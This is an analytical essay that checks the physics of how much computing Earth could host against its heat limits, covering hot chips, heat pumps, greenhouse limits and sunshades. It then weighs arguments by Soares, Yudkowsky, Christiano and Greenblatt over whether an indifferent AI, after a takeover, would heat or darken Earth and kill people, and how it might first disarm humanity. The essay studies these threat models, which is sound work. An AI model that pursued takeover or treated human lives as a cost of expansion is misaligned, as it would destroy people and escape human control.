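Much of this gap reflects low investment. NASA's transistors have gates 3 micrometres long, about the feature size of Intel's 8086 processor in 1978, which had 29,000 transistors. Neudeck and colleagues kept the gates at that length because the thickness of silicon carbide layers still varies, and transistors with shorter gates might not switch off properly. They expect shorter gates to become practical once the layers are more uniform. Even without shorter gates, better printing equipment lets them fit a logic gate into about a quarter of the area. But according to NASA's *Silicon Carbide Electronics and Sensors*,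 the agency would return to the older design if it could not pay an outside factory for the work.

DARPA has paid for much of the recent research, on a modest scale. It gave BAE Systems $12 million to develop heat-resistant sensors, according to Microwave Journal's *BAE Systems to develop high bandwidth pressure sensor for extreme temperature environments*, and gave a smaller firm $10.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Ozark Integrated Circuits to develop high-temperature electronic components* (2024). A leading-edge silicon factory costs more than a thousand times as much as either award. In May 2026, DARPA requested proposals for gates that switch in under 500 nanoseconds at 800 °C. That would be fast enough for the sensors and engine controls that buyers want, and nobody has had a reason to build an AI processor for such temperatures.

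The high voltages also look like a solvable engineering problem. NASA's earlier circuits run on +25 and −25 volt supplies and draw current constantly. The Kyoto group's 2021 logic gate worked at 300 °C on 1.4 volts. It pairs n-type and p-type transistors so that little current flows except during switching. Mitsuaki Kaneko, who leads the group's work on these transistors, told Kyoto University that the field had stalled because researchers applied "silicon-era thinking to a fundamentally different material."

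Physical limits do make hot electronics perform worse, but by far too little to explain a millionfold gap. Electrons in a hot crystal collide more often with its vibrating atoms, which lowers their mobility. Liu and colleagues report that mobility in gallium nitride falls as temperature to the power of 1.8 to 2.6, so it is 2.5 to 4 times lower at 500 K than at 300 K. Very short transistors are less affected because their electrons already move at close to top speed. Holes move poorly in gallium nitride at any temperature, so it is hard to build efficient logic that pairs transistors using holes with transistors using electrons. Leakage also rises with heat in every material, which is a central point in the case for cold computing.

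Heat could also make transistors harder to shrink, because the time an atom takes to diffuse across a layer grows with the square of the layer's thickness. If a stray metal atom needed 421 days to cross 3 micrometres, it would cross 30 nanometres in about an hour. NASA's chips may have lasted as long as they did partly because their features are large, and a dense processor at 500 °C might need new materials throughout, as the Southern California memory did. Atoms diffuse much more slowly at 260 °C, so dense chips seem considerably more plausible for a 500 K Earth than for Venus.

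### Using heat pumps to keep the chips cooler

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by using heat pumps to keep its chips cool while only the radiator gets hot. As with the refrigerated chips at 77 K, moving heat Q from temperature T₁ up to T₂ takes at least Q(T₂/T₁ − 1) of work. With chips at 350 K and a radiator at 500 K, the system would use at least 43% more power than the chips alone.

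An ideal radiator at 500 K sheds 3,544 watts per square metre, of which 2,481 would be chip heat and the rest would come from the pump's work. A 350 K radiator without a pump sheds only 851. The ideal pump therefore lets each square metre of radiator serve 2.9 times as many chips. In general the gain is (T₂/T₁)³, because the pump raises total radiation by a factor of (T₂/T₁)⁴, but only a fraction T₁/T₂ of that radiation is chip heat.

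Real heat pumps lose energy to friction, electrical resistance and imperfect heat exchange. Large ones often reach about half the ideal efficiency, and the refrigerators that Kang and Yu assumed for their cold chips reach about a third.

| 350 K chips | Pump work per joule of chip heat | Chip heat shed, W/m² | Compared with no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pump, 350 K radiator | 0 | 851 | 1 |
| Ideal pump, 500 K radiator | 0.43 J | 2,481 | 2.9 |
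| Half the ideal efficiency | 0.86 J | 1,908 | 2.2 |
| A third of the ideal efficiency | 1.29 J | 1,550 | 1.8 |

The pump would do worse than no pump only if its efficiency fell below about 14% of the ideal. The gains are larger on the ideal airless Earth. After subtracting absorbed sunlight, the hot planet could run 3.8 times as many 350 K chips with an ideal pump, 2.9 times as many at half the ideal efficiency and 2.4 times as many at a third.

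These figures leave out the temperature drops between the chip, the pump and the radiator. The drops would make the pump work harder, but they would also force a radiator without a pump to be cooler than its chips. The pump's energy use is a larger drawback. At a third of the ideal efficiency, the pump would use more power than the chips, so an AI would choose this arrangement only if it had plenty of energy but too few ways to get rid of heat.

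Heat pumps for this job would need some development. Most industrial heat pumps today deliver heat at no more than about 150 °C, because hotter ones need different working fluids, seals and lubricants. But jet engines already compress air to well over 500 K (227 °C), so the temperature itself is no obstacle. Reliability might be a greater worry, because the chips would sit in insulated rooms on a planet much too hot for them. If the pumps stopped for long, the rooms would warm towards 227 °C and the solder would melt.

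## The surface temperature that would give the most computing

A hotter planet sheds more heat, but each computation on it may use more energy. One formula can weigh these effects against each other. If T is the surface temperature of the ideal airless Earth, the computing rate of each square metre is

R(T) = (σT⁴ − 240) / e(T)

The numerator is the heat budget in watts per square metre, and e(T) is the energy in joules that one computation uses at temperature T. The formula assumes the AI has enough chips and power that only heat removal limits its computing. It also assumes the chips are as hot as the surface.

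### From the fourth power to the third

Ignoring absorbed sunlight, the computing rate R rises as T⁴ if a computation uses the same energy at every temperature. At the Landauer limit, the energy per computation e(T) is kT ln 2, so R rises as T³. Heating the planet from 300 K to 500 K would multiply R by 7.7 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Including absorbed sunlight raises these factors to 15 and 9.

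The T³ law appears in Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which asks how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if only the laws of physics limited it. The answer is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, with all of its mass converted to energy and its memory at 590 million K. Such a machine would make errors, and it would have to get rid of the erroneous bits as radiation. Each square metre of its surface could shed

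B = π²k³T³ / (60 ln 2 ħ³c²)

bits per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. This is the same as σT³/(k ln 2), the Stefan-Boltzmann law divided by the Landauer limit. It gives 1.6 × 10²³ bits at 300 K and 7.4 × 10²³ at 500 K. Even at 590 million K, the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations, and Lloyd suggests running it below its top speed for that reason.

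Lloyd also found that each bit can undergo at most about kT/ħ operations per second, so hot matter can compute faster than cold matter. At 300 K this limit is about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, roughly ten thousand times the clock speed of today's processors, so it gives an AI no practical reason to heat its chips.

Real transistors may gain less from heat than the Landauer limit allows. If an AI raised its chips' voltage in proportion to temperature to keep leakage down, e would rise as T² and the computing rate only as T². A 500 K planet would then compute 5.4 times as fast as a 300 K one.

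### Adding the power stations

The formula treats the energy as if it arrived as electricity, but most power stations make electricity from heat. Suppose a reactor supplies heat at a temperature T_h. An ideal heat engine that releases its waste heat at the surface temperature T can turn a fraction 1 − T/T_h into electricity. The chips turn the electricity back into heat, so all of the reactor's heat eventually leaves the planet at temperature T. The computing rate becomes

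R(T) = (σT⁴ − 240)(1 − T/T_h) / e(T)

A hotter surface now reduces the electricity the engine gets from each joule, even if the chips work equally well when hot. With a fixed energy per computation, and ignoring sunlight, R is proportional to T⁴ − T⁵/T_h. It peaks where 4T³ = 5T⁴/T_h, which gives T = (4/5)T_h. At the Landauer limit, R is proportional to T³ − T⁴/T_h and peaks at (3/4)T_h. For chips whose energy per computation rises as T², the peak is at (2/3)T_h.

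With a 1,000 K source, the best surface temperatures are therefore 800 K, 750 K and 667 K. Adding the sunlight back raises them by less than 10 degrees. All of these are far above what dense electronics can withstand, so an AI that kept heating the planet would reach the limits of its materials long before falling power-station efficiency became a reason to stop.

The source temperature could be lower, though. Water-cooled nuclear reactors supply heat at about 600 K, which would put the best surface temperature at about 450 K at the Landauer limit and 480 K with a fixed energy per computation. A fusion plasma is at more than 100 million K, but most of its heat is collected by walls that have to stay solid and coolant that has to stay contained, so T_h might not be much above 1,000 K. Even with a 1,000 K source, the advantage of a 500 K surface over a 300 K one falls from 15 times to 11 with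 a fixed energy per computation, and from 9 times to 6.5 at the Landauer limit.

The same calculation applies to machines in space. Wright considers a single satellite that does work with a star's light and finds that, ignoring melting, it should orbit at about 1.6 times the star's radius. A satellite there would be at four fifths of the star's surface temperature, or about 4,600 K near the Sun. At more practical temperatures, NASA's Johnson Space Center (1976) also favoured hot radiators for power plants in space, because the radiator was the heaviest part. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Heat Exchanger Area Distribution and Low-Temperature Heat Sink Temperature*, modelled a heat engine for space with a fixed total area of heat exchangers and also found a best temperature for the cold end.

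### Adding leakage

Leakage lowers the optimum much more than power stations do. Suppose that at 350 K a chip loses 20% as much energy to leakage as it uses for switching, and that leakage doubles with every 20 degrees. If e₀ is the switching energy, then

e(T) = e₀ [1 + 0.2 × 2^((T − 350)/20)]

The 20% and the 20 degrees are both illustrative assumptions, and real chips vary widely. With electricity supplied directly and sunlight included, the computing rate peaks at about 382 K, or 109 °C. At that temperature, one more degree of warming would raise both the heat budget and the energy per computation by 1.3%. Above that temperature, leakage grows faster than the heat budget.

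At its peak, this planet computes 2.8 times as fast as it would at 300 K, and the rate stays within about 16% of that maximum from 350 K to 410 K. At 500 K, the chips would lose 36 times as much energy to leakage as they used for switching, so the planet would do less than half as much computing as at 300 K, even with 15 times the heat budget.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

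| Assumption | Best surface temperature | Computing rate compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 382 K (109 °C) | 2.8 |
| Leakage doubles every 10 degrees | 355 K (82 °C) | 2.4 |
| Leakage doubles every 30 degrees | 417 K (144 °C) | 3.7 |
| Leakage is 5% at 350 K | 415 K (142 °C) | 4.5 |
| Leakage is 50% at 350 K | 361 K (88 °C) | 2.1 |
| Chips are 35 degrees hotter than the surface | 355 K (82 °C) | 1.9 |
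| Power comes from an ideal engine with a 1,000 K source | 377 K (104 °C) | 2.5 |

All of these temperatures are well below 500 K and would kill people. Heating the planet would also increase computing only two to five times, and an AI might gain as much from a few years of better chip design.

These figures apply to one chip design used at every temperature, without heat pumps. If an AI could build dense silicon carbide processors that used about as much energy as today's silicon, leakage would matter much less and the optimum would be far higher. Heat pumps would also raise it. With pumps that reached a third of the ideal efficiency, chips kept at 350 K on a 500 K planet could do about twice as much computing as the same chips at the 382 K optimum.

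### Why a wet planet cannot shed much more heat

The idealized Earth has no air or water, but on the real Earth, water vapour keeps the temperature of the ground from determining how much heat reaches space.

When a planet is very cold, its air holds little water vapour. *Hot Hydrogen Climates near the inner edge of the Habitable Zone* (2019) finds that below about 250 K, in a model where vapour is the only greenhouse gas, heat loss stays close to σT⁴. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and the vapour absorbs the infrared radiation from the ground and lower air before it can escape. Most of the heat then leaves from a layer high in the atmosphere, above which there is too little vapour to absorb it.

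Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that once the air is mostly steam, the steam condenses as it rises and cools, which keeps it at the boiling point of water for its pressure. Each pressure level in the upper atmosphere therefore has a fixed temperature, however hot the ground is. Heating the ground adds steam at the bottom, but the layer that radiates to space stays at the same pressure and temperature, so it gives off the same amount of heat. Climate scientists call this the Simpson-Nakajima limit.

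Estimates of the limit are fairly close together. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, give 280 to 310 watts per square metre for a planet of Earth's mass and use 295. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites earlier calculations of 276 and 293, both of which hold up to surface temperatures of at least 1,750 K. Boukrouche, Lichtenberg and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Beyond runaway*, modelled an atmosphere with 260 bar of steam, about as much as Earth's oceans would produce (one bar is roughly today's air pressure at sea level). Heat loss stayed at about 283 watts per square metre as the surface warmed from 300 K to 1,800 K, a change that would make an ideal black surface radiate about 1,300 times as much.

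Heat from machines counts towards this limit just as sunlight does. Kane and Miles make the same point about planets heated from within by tides, whose atmospheres must shed the internal heat along with the absorbed starlight. Earth absorbs about 241 watts per square metre, which *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) describes as comfortably below the limit. The difference leaves room for about 40 to 70 watts per square metre of machine heat, or roughly 1,000 to 1,800 times humanity's present energy use.

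If the oceans stayed in place, heating the ground from 300 K to 500 K would gain the AI almost nothing, which is a serious problem for the argument that it would run Earth hot. The heat budget at 500 K would be only 40 to 70 watts per square metre, hardly more than the simple greenhouse model of Balbi and Lingam gives at 300 K. At 500 K, that model gives about 1,900 watts per square metre, and the ideal planet has a budget of 3,304.

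An AI that exceeded the limit would also lose control of the temperature. The surface would keep warming until it was hot enough to radiate at shorter wavelengths, which steam absorbs less. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that temperature at about 1,400 K, and Boukrouche and colleagues at 1,800 K with a full ocean's worth of steam. Rock starts to melt at around 1,600 K. No known computer would survive, so even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a strong reason to stay below the limit or find another way to get rid of its heat.

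The AI would have time to react, because the oceans absorb so much heat. Suppose machines gave off 219 watts per square metre, the ideal planet's whole budget at 300 K, on top of the sunlight the planet absorbs. If 283 watts per square metre escaped to space, the remaining 176 would warm the planet. Spread evenly through the oceans, that heat would take about 180 years to bring them to 100 °C, although the surface would warm much sooner.

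Goldblatt and Watson point out that the oceans would not all boil away at 100 °C, because evaporation raises the air pressure, which raises the boiling point. Some liquid water could remain up to 647 K. At 500 K, the steam above the sea would have a pressure of about 26 bar. Producing that steam would take only about a tenth of the ocean's water, so a deep sea would remain.

Covering Earth with solar panels could cause the same problem without fusion. A perfectly black Earth would absorb 340 watts per square metre, which is above the limit. Kane and Miles note that Earth stays below the limit only because it reflects some sunlight. The warming might therefore not stop at the 27 degrees that Balbi and Lingam's model gives. Clouds above the panels would still reflect some sunlight, so the outcome is less certain.

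### The best temperature with oceans

A wet planet can briefly lose heat faster than the Simpson-Nakajima limit while its air is still mostly nitrogen. Chaverot, Turbet and colleagues (2021), in *How does the background atmosphere affect the onset of the runaway greenhouse?*, explain this mainly by collisions between molecules. Collisions widen the range of wavelengths that water vapour absorbs, but collisions with nitrogen widen it less than collisions with other water molecules do. Air that contains little vapour also cools faster with height, so there is less vapour higher up. As the planet warms, heat loss therefore rises above the limit, then falls back towards it as the air becomes mostly water vapour.

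In a simple model, Goldblatt and Watson find that this overshoot always stays below about 385 watts per square metre. Even at that limit, the heat budget would be only 145 watts per square metre, less than the ideal planet has at 300 K. Past the peak, warming reduces heat loss, which causes more warming. An AI that wanted the most computing from a wet Earth would therefore keep it slightly cooler than the peak, to leave a margin for error.

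The surface temperature that would give the most computing is probably no more than a few tens of degrees above today's average, because at 100 °C water vapour would already make up half the air at the surface. That is far cooler than the planet in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it could still be too hot for most people to survive.

The size of the safe margin is uncertain. Chaverot and colleagues found that published models disagreed even with a tenth of a bar of nitrogen, and by up to 35 watts per square metre with ten bar. That is nearly as large as the lowest estimate of the whole heat budget. Kane and Miles cite one-dimensional models in which an Earth-like planet enters a runaway greenhouse state with only 6% more sunlight, and three-dimensional models in which a slowly rotating planet can tolerate about 40% more. Applied to the sunlight Earth now absorbs, those percentages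 equal about 14 and 96 watts per square metre.

Clouds and dry air account for much of the uncertainty. The simple models assume that the air holds as much vapour as it can. Goldblatt and Watson note that if this were true of today's tropics, they would already be in a local runaway. They avoid it because columns of drier air let heat escape. Nobody knows how much of this dry air would remain on a much warmer planet, or whether its clouds would reflect more sunlight or trap more heat. An AI could perhaps measure the margin by warming the planet slowly, but a mistake could destroy everything it had built there.

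### Getting heat past the air

The fourth-power gain would return if an AI could send heat to space without passing it through moist air, which it could do by placing its radiators above most of the atmosphere. In Boukrouche and colleagues' model with a 600 K surface, the layer that radiates most strongly is at a pressure of 0.004 to 0.01 bar, which in today's atmosphere occurs more than 30 kilometres up. If the AI acted while the air was still cool and dry, it could place the radiators lower, because more than nine tenths of today's water vapour is below about 6 kilometres.

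The AI could also radiate heat at wavelengths that air lets through. Water vapour absorbs relatively little between 8 and 12 micrometres, and again around 4. About a quarter of the radiation from a black surface at 500 K, roughly 900 watts per square metre, falls between 8 and 12 micrometres. A radiator that emitted only at those wavelengths could send most of this straight to space through clear, dry air. Humid air would block more of it, because absorption at these wavelengths grows with the square of the vapour pressure, and clouds would block it too. This method works best on a cool planet, so an AI that relied on it would have a reason to keep the air from warming.

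Lasers wouldn't help the AI get rid of waste heat. A laser beam carries almost no entropy, so turning the heat into a beam would require a colder place to put the entropy, and the AI is short of colder places.

The AI would have to remove nearly all of Earth's water as well as the atmosphere. The limit comes from calculations for a pure steam atmosphere, and a warm ocean with no air above it would soon produce one. Boukrouche and colleagues modelled a planet with 10 bar of steam, equivalent to about 5% of Earth's water. Its heat loss stayed flat until the surface reached 1,050 K, so draining 95% of the oceans would not help a planet at 500 K lose more heat.

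A hot planet eventually loses its steam, because sunlight splits water molecules high in the atmosphere and the hydrogen escapes into space. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that losing an ocean this way would take a few hundred million years. Launching the water into space would take at least 9 × 10²⁸ joules. If the launchers wasted as much energy as they delivered, their waste heat alone would use up the wet planet's whole heat budget for about 80,000 to 140,000 years. It would be much easier to leave the water in place and stop it from evaporating, for instance by freezing it or sealing it under an insulated cover.

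### Hot radiators over cool ground

With an insulated cover, the ground doesn't have to be hot, as long as the radiators are insulated from it and have a clear view of space.

Suppose an AI built radiators at 500 K above most of the air, covering a tenth of Earth's area, with their undersides insulated. They would shed an average of 354 watts per square metre of the whole planet. That is more than the heat budget of the ideal Earth at 300 K and at least five times that of the wet Earth. Sunlight would fall on the radiators, but a coating could reflect visible light and still emit infrared well, as it does on many spacecraft radiators. The ground below would lose some sunlight but would not have to warm.

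Radiators at ground level would do far worse. In a light breeze, a 500 K panel might lose around 2,000 watts per square metre directly to the air, in addition to the 3,544 it radiates. At most about 900 of the radiated watts could escape through the gap between 8 and 12 micrometres. About five sixths of the panel's heat would therefore end up in the air and count towards the limit, so the panel would be little better than pumping hot water into a river.

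Moving the heat up would be very hard, because it would take coolant pipes 30 kilometres tall. It might be simpler to put the computers up there too and send them power from below. An AI that could do that over a tenth of the planet could probably put the computers in orbit instead, where nothing blocks the radiators. The ground heats up if an AI gets rid of its heat in the way that is easiest at first, by releasing it into the nearest air or water. On a planet with oceans, that method stops working at about a thousand times today's energy use.

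### Reflecting sunlight instead

An AI could also block sunlight so that machines could release more heat without warming the surface. Each watt of sunlight that Earth doesn't absorb allows one more watt of machine heat, so blocking all of it would allow about 240 more watts per square metre.

On the ideal Earth at 300 K, blocking the sunlight would more than double the heat budget, from 219 to 459 watts per square metre. To get the same increase by heating, the AI would have to warm the surface to 333 K (60 °C). Blocking sunlight helps less on a hotter planet, and at 500 K it would add only 7% to the budget.

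Blocking sunlight is even more useful on a wet planet. With a limit of 283 watts per square metre, the real Earth has room for about 43 watts of machine heat per square metre in full sunlight and 283 in total darkness, more than six times as much. While the oceans remained, warming the surface could not match that gain unless the temperature reached at least 1,000 K. If machine heat replaced the missing sunlight and was spread evenly over the planet, the average temperature could stay at today's 288 K while machines used about 6,000 times as much energy as humanity does now.

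Goldblatt and Watson discuss the same remedy for a different danger, the slow brightening of the Sun, which they expect to cause a runaway greenhouse in around two billion years. They consider reflective particles in the upper atmosphere too short-lived for a permanent problem. They also describe a proposal for millions of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun, which would block 1.8% of the sunlight. Of the roughly 6 watts per square metre blocked, Earth would have absorbed about 4, so the shades would offset the heat from about a hundred times today's energy use. They might last only decades, but an AI with a large industry could presumably keep replacing them.

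Blocking sunlight makes sense only if the AI has a better source of power, since it could otherwise use the sunlight. A 25%-efficient solar panel yields 0.25 joules of electricity for each joule of sunlight it absorbs, and the planet has to shed the whole joule as heat. An ideal power station with a 1,000 K heat source and a 300 K surface would yield 0.7 joules for the same heat. Replacing sunlight with fusion could therefore nearly triple the computing done for each watt the planet sheds, or raise it by about 60% if the fusion plants were 40% efficient.

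Complete darkness would end photosynthesis, and with it most life on the surface, even if the temperature never changed. Blocking half the sunlight would be less drastic, leaving the ground at noon about as bright as on a lightly overcast day. It would still free 120 watts per square metre, enough for about 3,000 times humanity's present energy use at today's average temperature.

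## What keeping Earth livable would cost an indifferent AI

An indifferent AI would heat Earth if it gained anything by doing so, after accounting for damage to its own machines and any trouble people could still cause. It would give no weight to human deaths, so even a tiny net gain would be enough. People often object that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and lose almost nothing, because Earth is such a tiny part of the universe. They are probably right about the size of the loss, but it matters only if the AI has some reason, even a very weak one, to keep people alive.

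### From a faster start to more galaxies

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that burned living things for fuel could think faster, design faster or launch its probes sooner. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year some galaxies become unreachable for any probe that hasn't already left. A slightly faster start on Earth could therefore let the AI reach more galaxies.

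Asked why the AI wouldn't mine asteroids instead, Soares replied that it can take the asteroids, the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each supplies more energy than it takes to harvest. Like Yudkowsky, he added that the AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival.

Living things contain a modest amount of energy. They hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or thirty years of humanity's present energy use. An industry a thousand times larger than today's would use that much in twelve days. Heat would give an AI in a hurry a better reason to ruin Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of their book's online supplement: "Refusing to use up the Earth costs time."

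In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Soares that he should put numbers on his argument. Christiano guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He estimated that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year", or by only hours or days if AI progress were as sudden as he thinks MIRI expects. He thought climate damage from rapid industry was a much more plausible cause of human deaths than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun.

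Christiano accepted that careless industry could wreck the climate and kill a lot of people. But he argued that even a very slight preference about humans would outweigh the small gain to the AI, and that Soares had not shown AIs would lack such a preference. Soares answered that his post covered only an AI that was utterly indifferent. They disagree mainly about how likely such an AI is.

### What a delay costs

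Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, defines the affectable universe as everything that a civilisation starting from here could still influence. It holds about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the loss from waiting at about one part in five billion a year. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives the yearly loss as about 160 billion stars, which agrees well with Ord's fraction.

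| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 440 million |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 13 billion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 160 billion |
| 3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 480 billion |

On these figures, the AI would lose a billionth of its resources by waiting five years and a trillionth by waiting about two days, so Christiano's figure of a month falls within his own range. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. The Sun uses about one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year, so if the Sun is typical, burned fuel increases the loss by less than a tenth.

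A patient AI that kept Earth livable would lose a very small share of the computing it could have had, but that share still amounts to 13 billion stars' worth. A truly indifferent AI would therefore choose the stars over keeping Earth livable.

### How long the delay would be

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the delay more closely. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive, in shelters if necessary, would probably slow an AI's industry by less than a month. In the discussion of his post, he estimated that preserving Earth itself would cause a longer delay, under three years and probably under one. Storing people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less. He calls the notes low-effort and does not derive the delays, but they can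 be roughly checked using the physics of heat.

In Balbi and Lingam's model, Earth warms by two degrees when machines use about 170 times as much energy as humanity does now. With its oceans in place, Earth could support roughly 1,000 to 1,800 times present energy use before it risked a runaway greenhouse effect. An AI that stopped at two degrees could therefore run a sixth to a tenth of the industry it could otherwise run on the ground.

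This would hardly matter if machines could copy themselves as fast in space as on Earth, because the AI could keep growing in space. But it might first have to send up a large stock of chips. If the hotter Earth could make them in a month, the cooler Earth would need six to ten months, a delay within Greenblatt's estimate of how long preserving the planet would hold the AI back.

The worst case for people is an industry in space that can't make anything for itself. If the AI used a tenth of its power for launches that were 10% efficient, lifting 10¹⁷ kilograms of equipment from Earth would take about 560 to 980 years near the runaway limit, compared with 5,900 years at two degrees of warming. Waiting an extra 5,000 years would put about a millionth of the reachable universe out of the AI's reach, thousands of times more than a delay of a few months would.

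Shading Earth could shorten the wait, because blocking half the sunlight would let the AI run more machines without warming the planet. The heat wouldn't kill people, but they would have dim days and poor harvests, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop at blocking half.

### A little sunlight

Once an AI has a Dyson swarm, it no longer needs Earth's surface, but it could still use the sunlight that falls there. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculated that Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth would mean giving up that share of the Sun's energy. He argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't do this just because the share is small, as Bernard Arnault, who has 170 billion dollars, wouldn't send a stranger the same share of his wealth, 77 dollars, just because he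 can afford to.

Several commenters objected to the Arnault example. Arnault has given roughly 100 million dollars to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. He would run out of money if he gave 77 dollars to everyone who might ask, but humanity is asking only to keep the one Earth it already has. Another commenter answered that humans would be just one of countless causes an AI could support. Yudkowsky explained that he meant only that Arnault does not spend money on goals he has no interest in. That point is enough for the argument about a fully indifferent AI, which would have no interest in keeping Earth livable for humans.

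The share of its resources that the AI would give up is also much smaller than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it expects to leave the solar system. One commenter pointed out that the Sun would then be a minute part of its resources, which makes the share smaller by a factor of around 10²⁰. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight could still slow the AI down at the start, but if it spent ten years building probes with the Sun's whole output, the delay would be only about a seventh of a second. The AI would give up far more by preserving Earth during the early industrial growth than by leaving it some sunlight afterwards.

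A gap might not save Earth, though, because the swarm has to get rid of its own waste heat, which could overheat the planet even if there were no machines on it. Soares expected Earth to freeze once a swarm enclosed the Sun, but he and Yudkowsky warn in their online supplement that infrared from the collectors would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. If the swarm were inside Earth's orbit and radiated equally in all directions, Earth could absorb up to 340 watts of infrared per square metre of surface. Sunlight through the gap would add about 240, bringing the total to about twice what a planet with oceans can radiate. The danger may be smaller than this total suggests, because the upper air would absorb some of the infrared and send it back to space before it warmed the ground.

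To prevent this, the AI would have to point its radiators away from Earth or build a shield. It would also have to keep the gap in line with Earth, which is awkward because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. Anyone able to build a Dyson swarm could probably do all of this, but an AI would do it only if it had some reason to.

### Impatience and rivals

Only an AI that cares about the very distant future would lose little from these delays. An AI that valued each year's computing 5% less than the previous year's would lose about 0.4% of everything it valued by waiting a month, which is about 250 million times the share the patient AI would lose. One that cared only about the next thousand years would lose about a thousandth by waiting a year. Both would need a much stronger reason to spare people. Greenblatt notes, however, that impatient AIs would have less to gain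 from a slow takeover and might be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

An AI that wants to do the most computing in total and expects to leave Earth also has a reason to hurry, because every year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. It would be less hurried if it had to stay, because the argument for cold computing would then be a reason to use its fuel slowly.

An AI with rivals could lose far more from even a short delay. Suppose two equally large AIs double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one stops for a month to protect Earth, it ends up half as large as the other and gets a third of the universe instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, which is about twenty billion times the fraction a lone AI would lose from the same delay. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason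 for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

Heat makes the race worse because all the AIs on Earth would share one heat budget. An AI that held back would leave more of it for its rivals, and people would still suffer the warming. The AIs could agree on a limit, and even indifferent ones would want to avoid a runaway greenhouse that destroyed their machines, but they would set the limit to suit the machines. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

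Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, that AI would have plenty of time to spare people, and whether it spared them would depend on its goals.

Overheating people who are still in their homes may also be harder than it sounds. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that people would fight back, so runaway industry is unlikely to kill them while they just watch. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Governments do seem unlikely to let the planet warm by ten degrees without attacking the factories responsible. An AI would probably have to defeat or disarm humanity before it could heat Earth that far, and people might already be dead by then.

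### If the AI cares a little

Christiano compared an AI's spending with what people give up for things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and he thought most societies would spend much more than that to protect the environment, help aliens or avoid killing strangers. By the same measure, a one-year delay would cost the equivalent of humanity as a whole spending about 20,000 dollars a year.

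The comparison assumes that an AI would set aside a share of whatever it has, as people often do. One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something doesn't usually work that way. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a universe with humans might likewise prefer one more galaxy of computers to keeping humans, and even a billionth of the reachable universe is about twenty galaxies.

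Greenblatt replied that he meant being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even if they wanted the galaxy very much. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans already using some of it.

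The commenter's objection is especially strong for a compute-maximizing AI. If the AI values only the number of computations, it will always choose more of them over keeping Earth livable. If it wants computing mainly as a means to a jumble of other goals, which seems more likely for anything trained on human writing, those goals could include some respect for the people already here. That respect might be too weak to prevent a takeover but strong enough for the AI to give up a month for their sake.

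It might also turn into a preference for altered humans, as Soares warned with his comparison of wolves and dogs.

### What living people might be worth to it

An AI that cared nothing for people might still find them useful, but ordinary trade is a weak reason to expect this. Yudkowsky points out that the law of comparative advantage, by which even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade, doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn enough to live. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the price of their hay. Humans would have to produce more value for the AI than it could get from their land, sunlight and share of the heat budget. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, another part of the book's supplement, argues that a superintelligence would also have no practical reason to honour a bargain, since people couldn't punish it for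 breaking it.

One critic of Yudkowsky's post replied that violence can be easy without being worthwhile. The United States could easily invade Costa Rica, but it would lose more than it gained. An AI would similarly weigh the benefits of killing people against the resources needed to fight them and the harm of looking untrustworthy to other AIs. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would hunt people down for their atoms. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would heat the planet, because a powerful AI would gain time from the heat without attacking anyone directly.

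Carl Shulman largely agreed with Christiano and added reasons an AI might spare people even without kindness. People might have scientific value, or other powerful beings might one day reward the AI for keeping them alive. These could be aliens, or whoever was running a simulation to see how the AI treated its creators. If the AI thought there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that sparing humans would save everything it had, it should accept a delay of up to five years.

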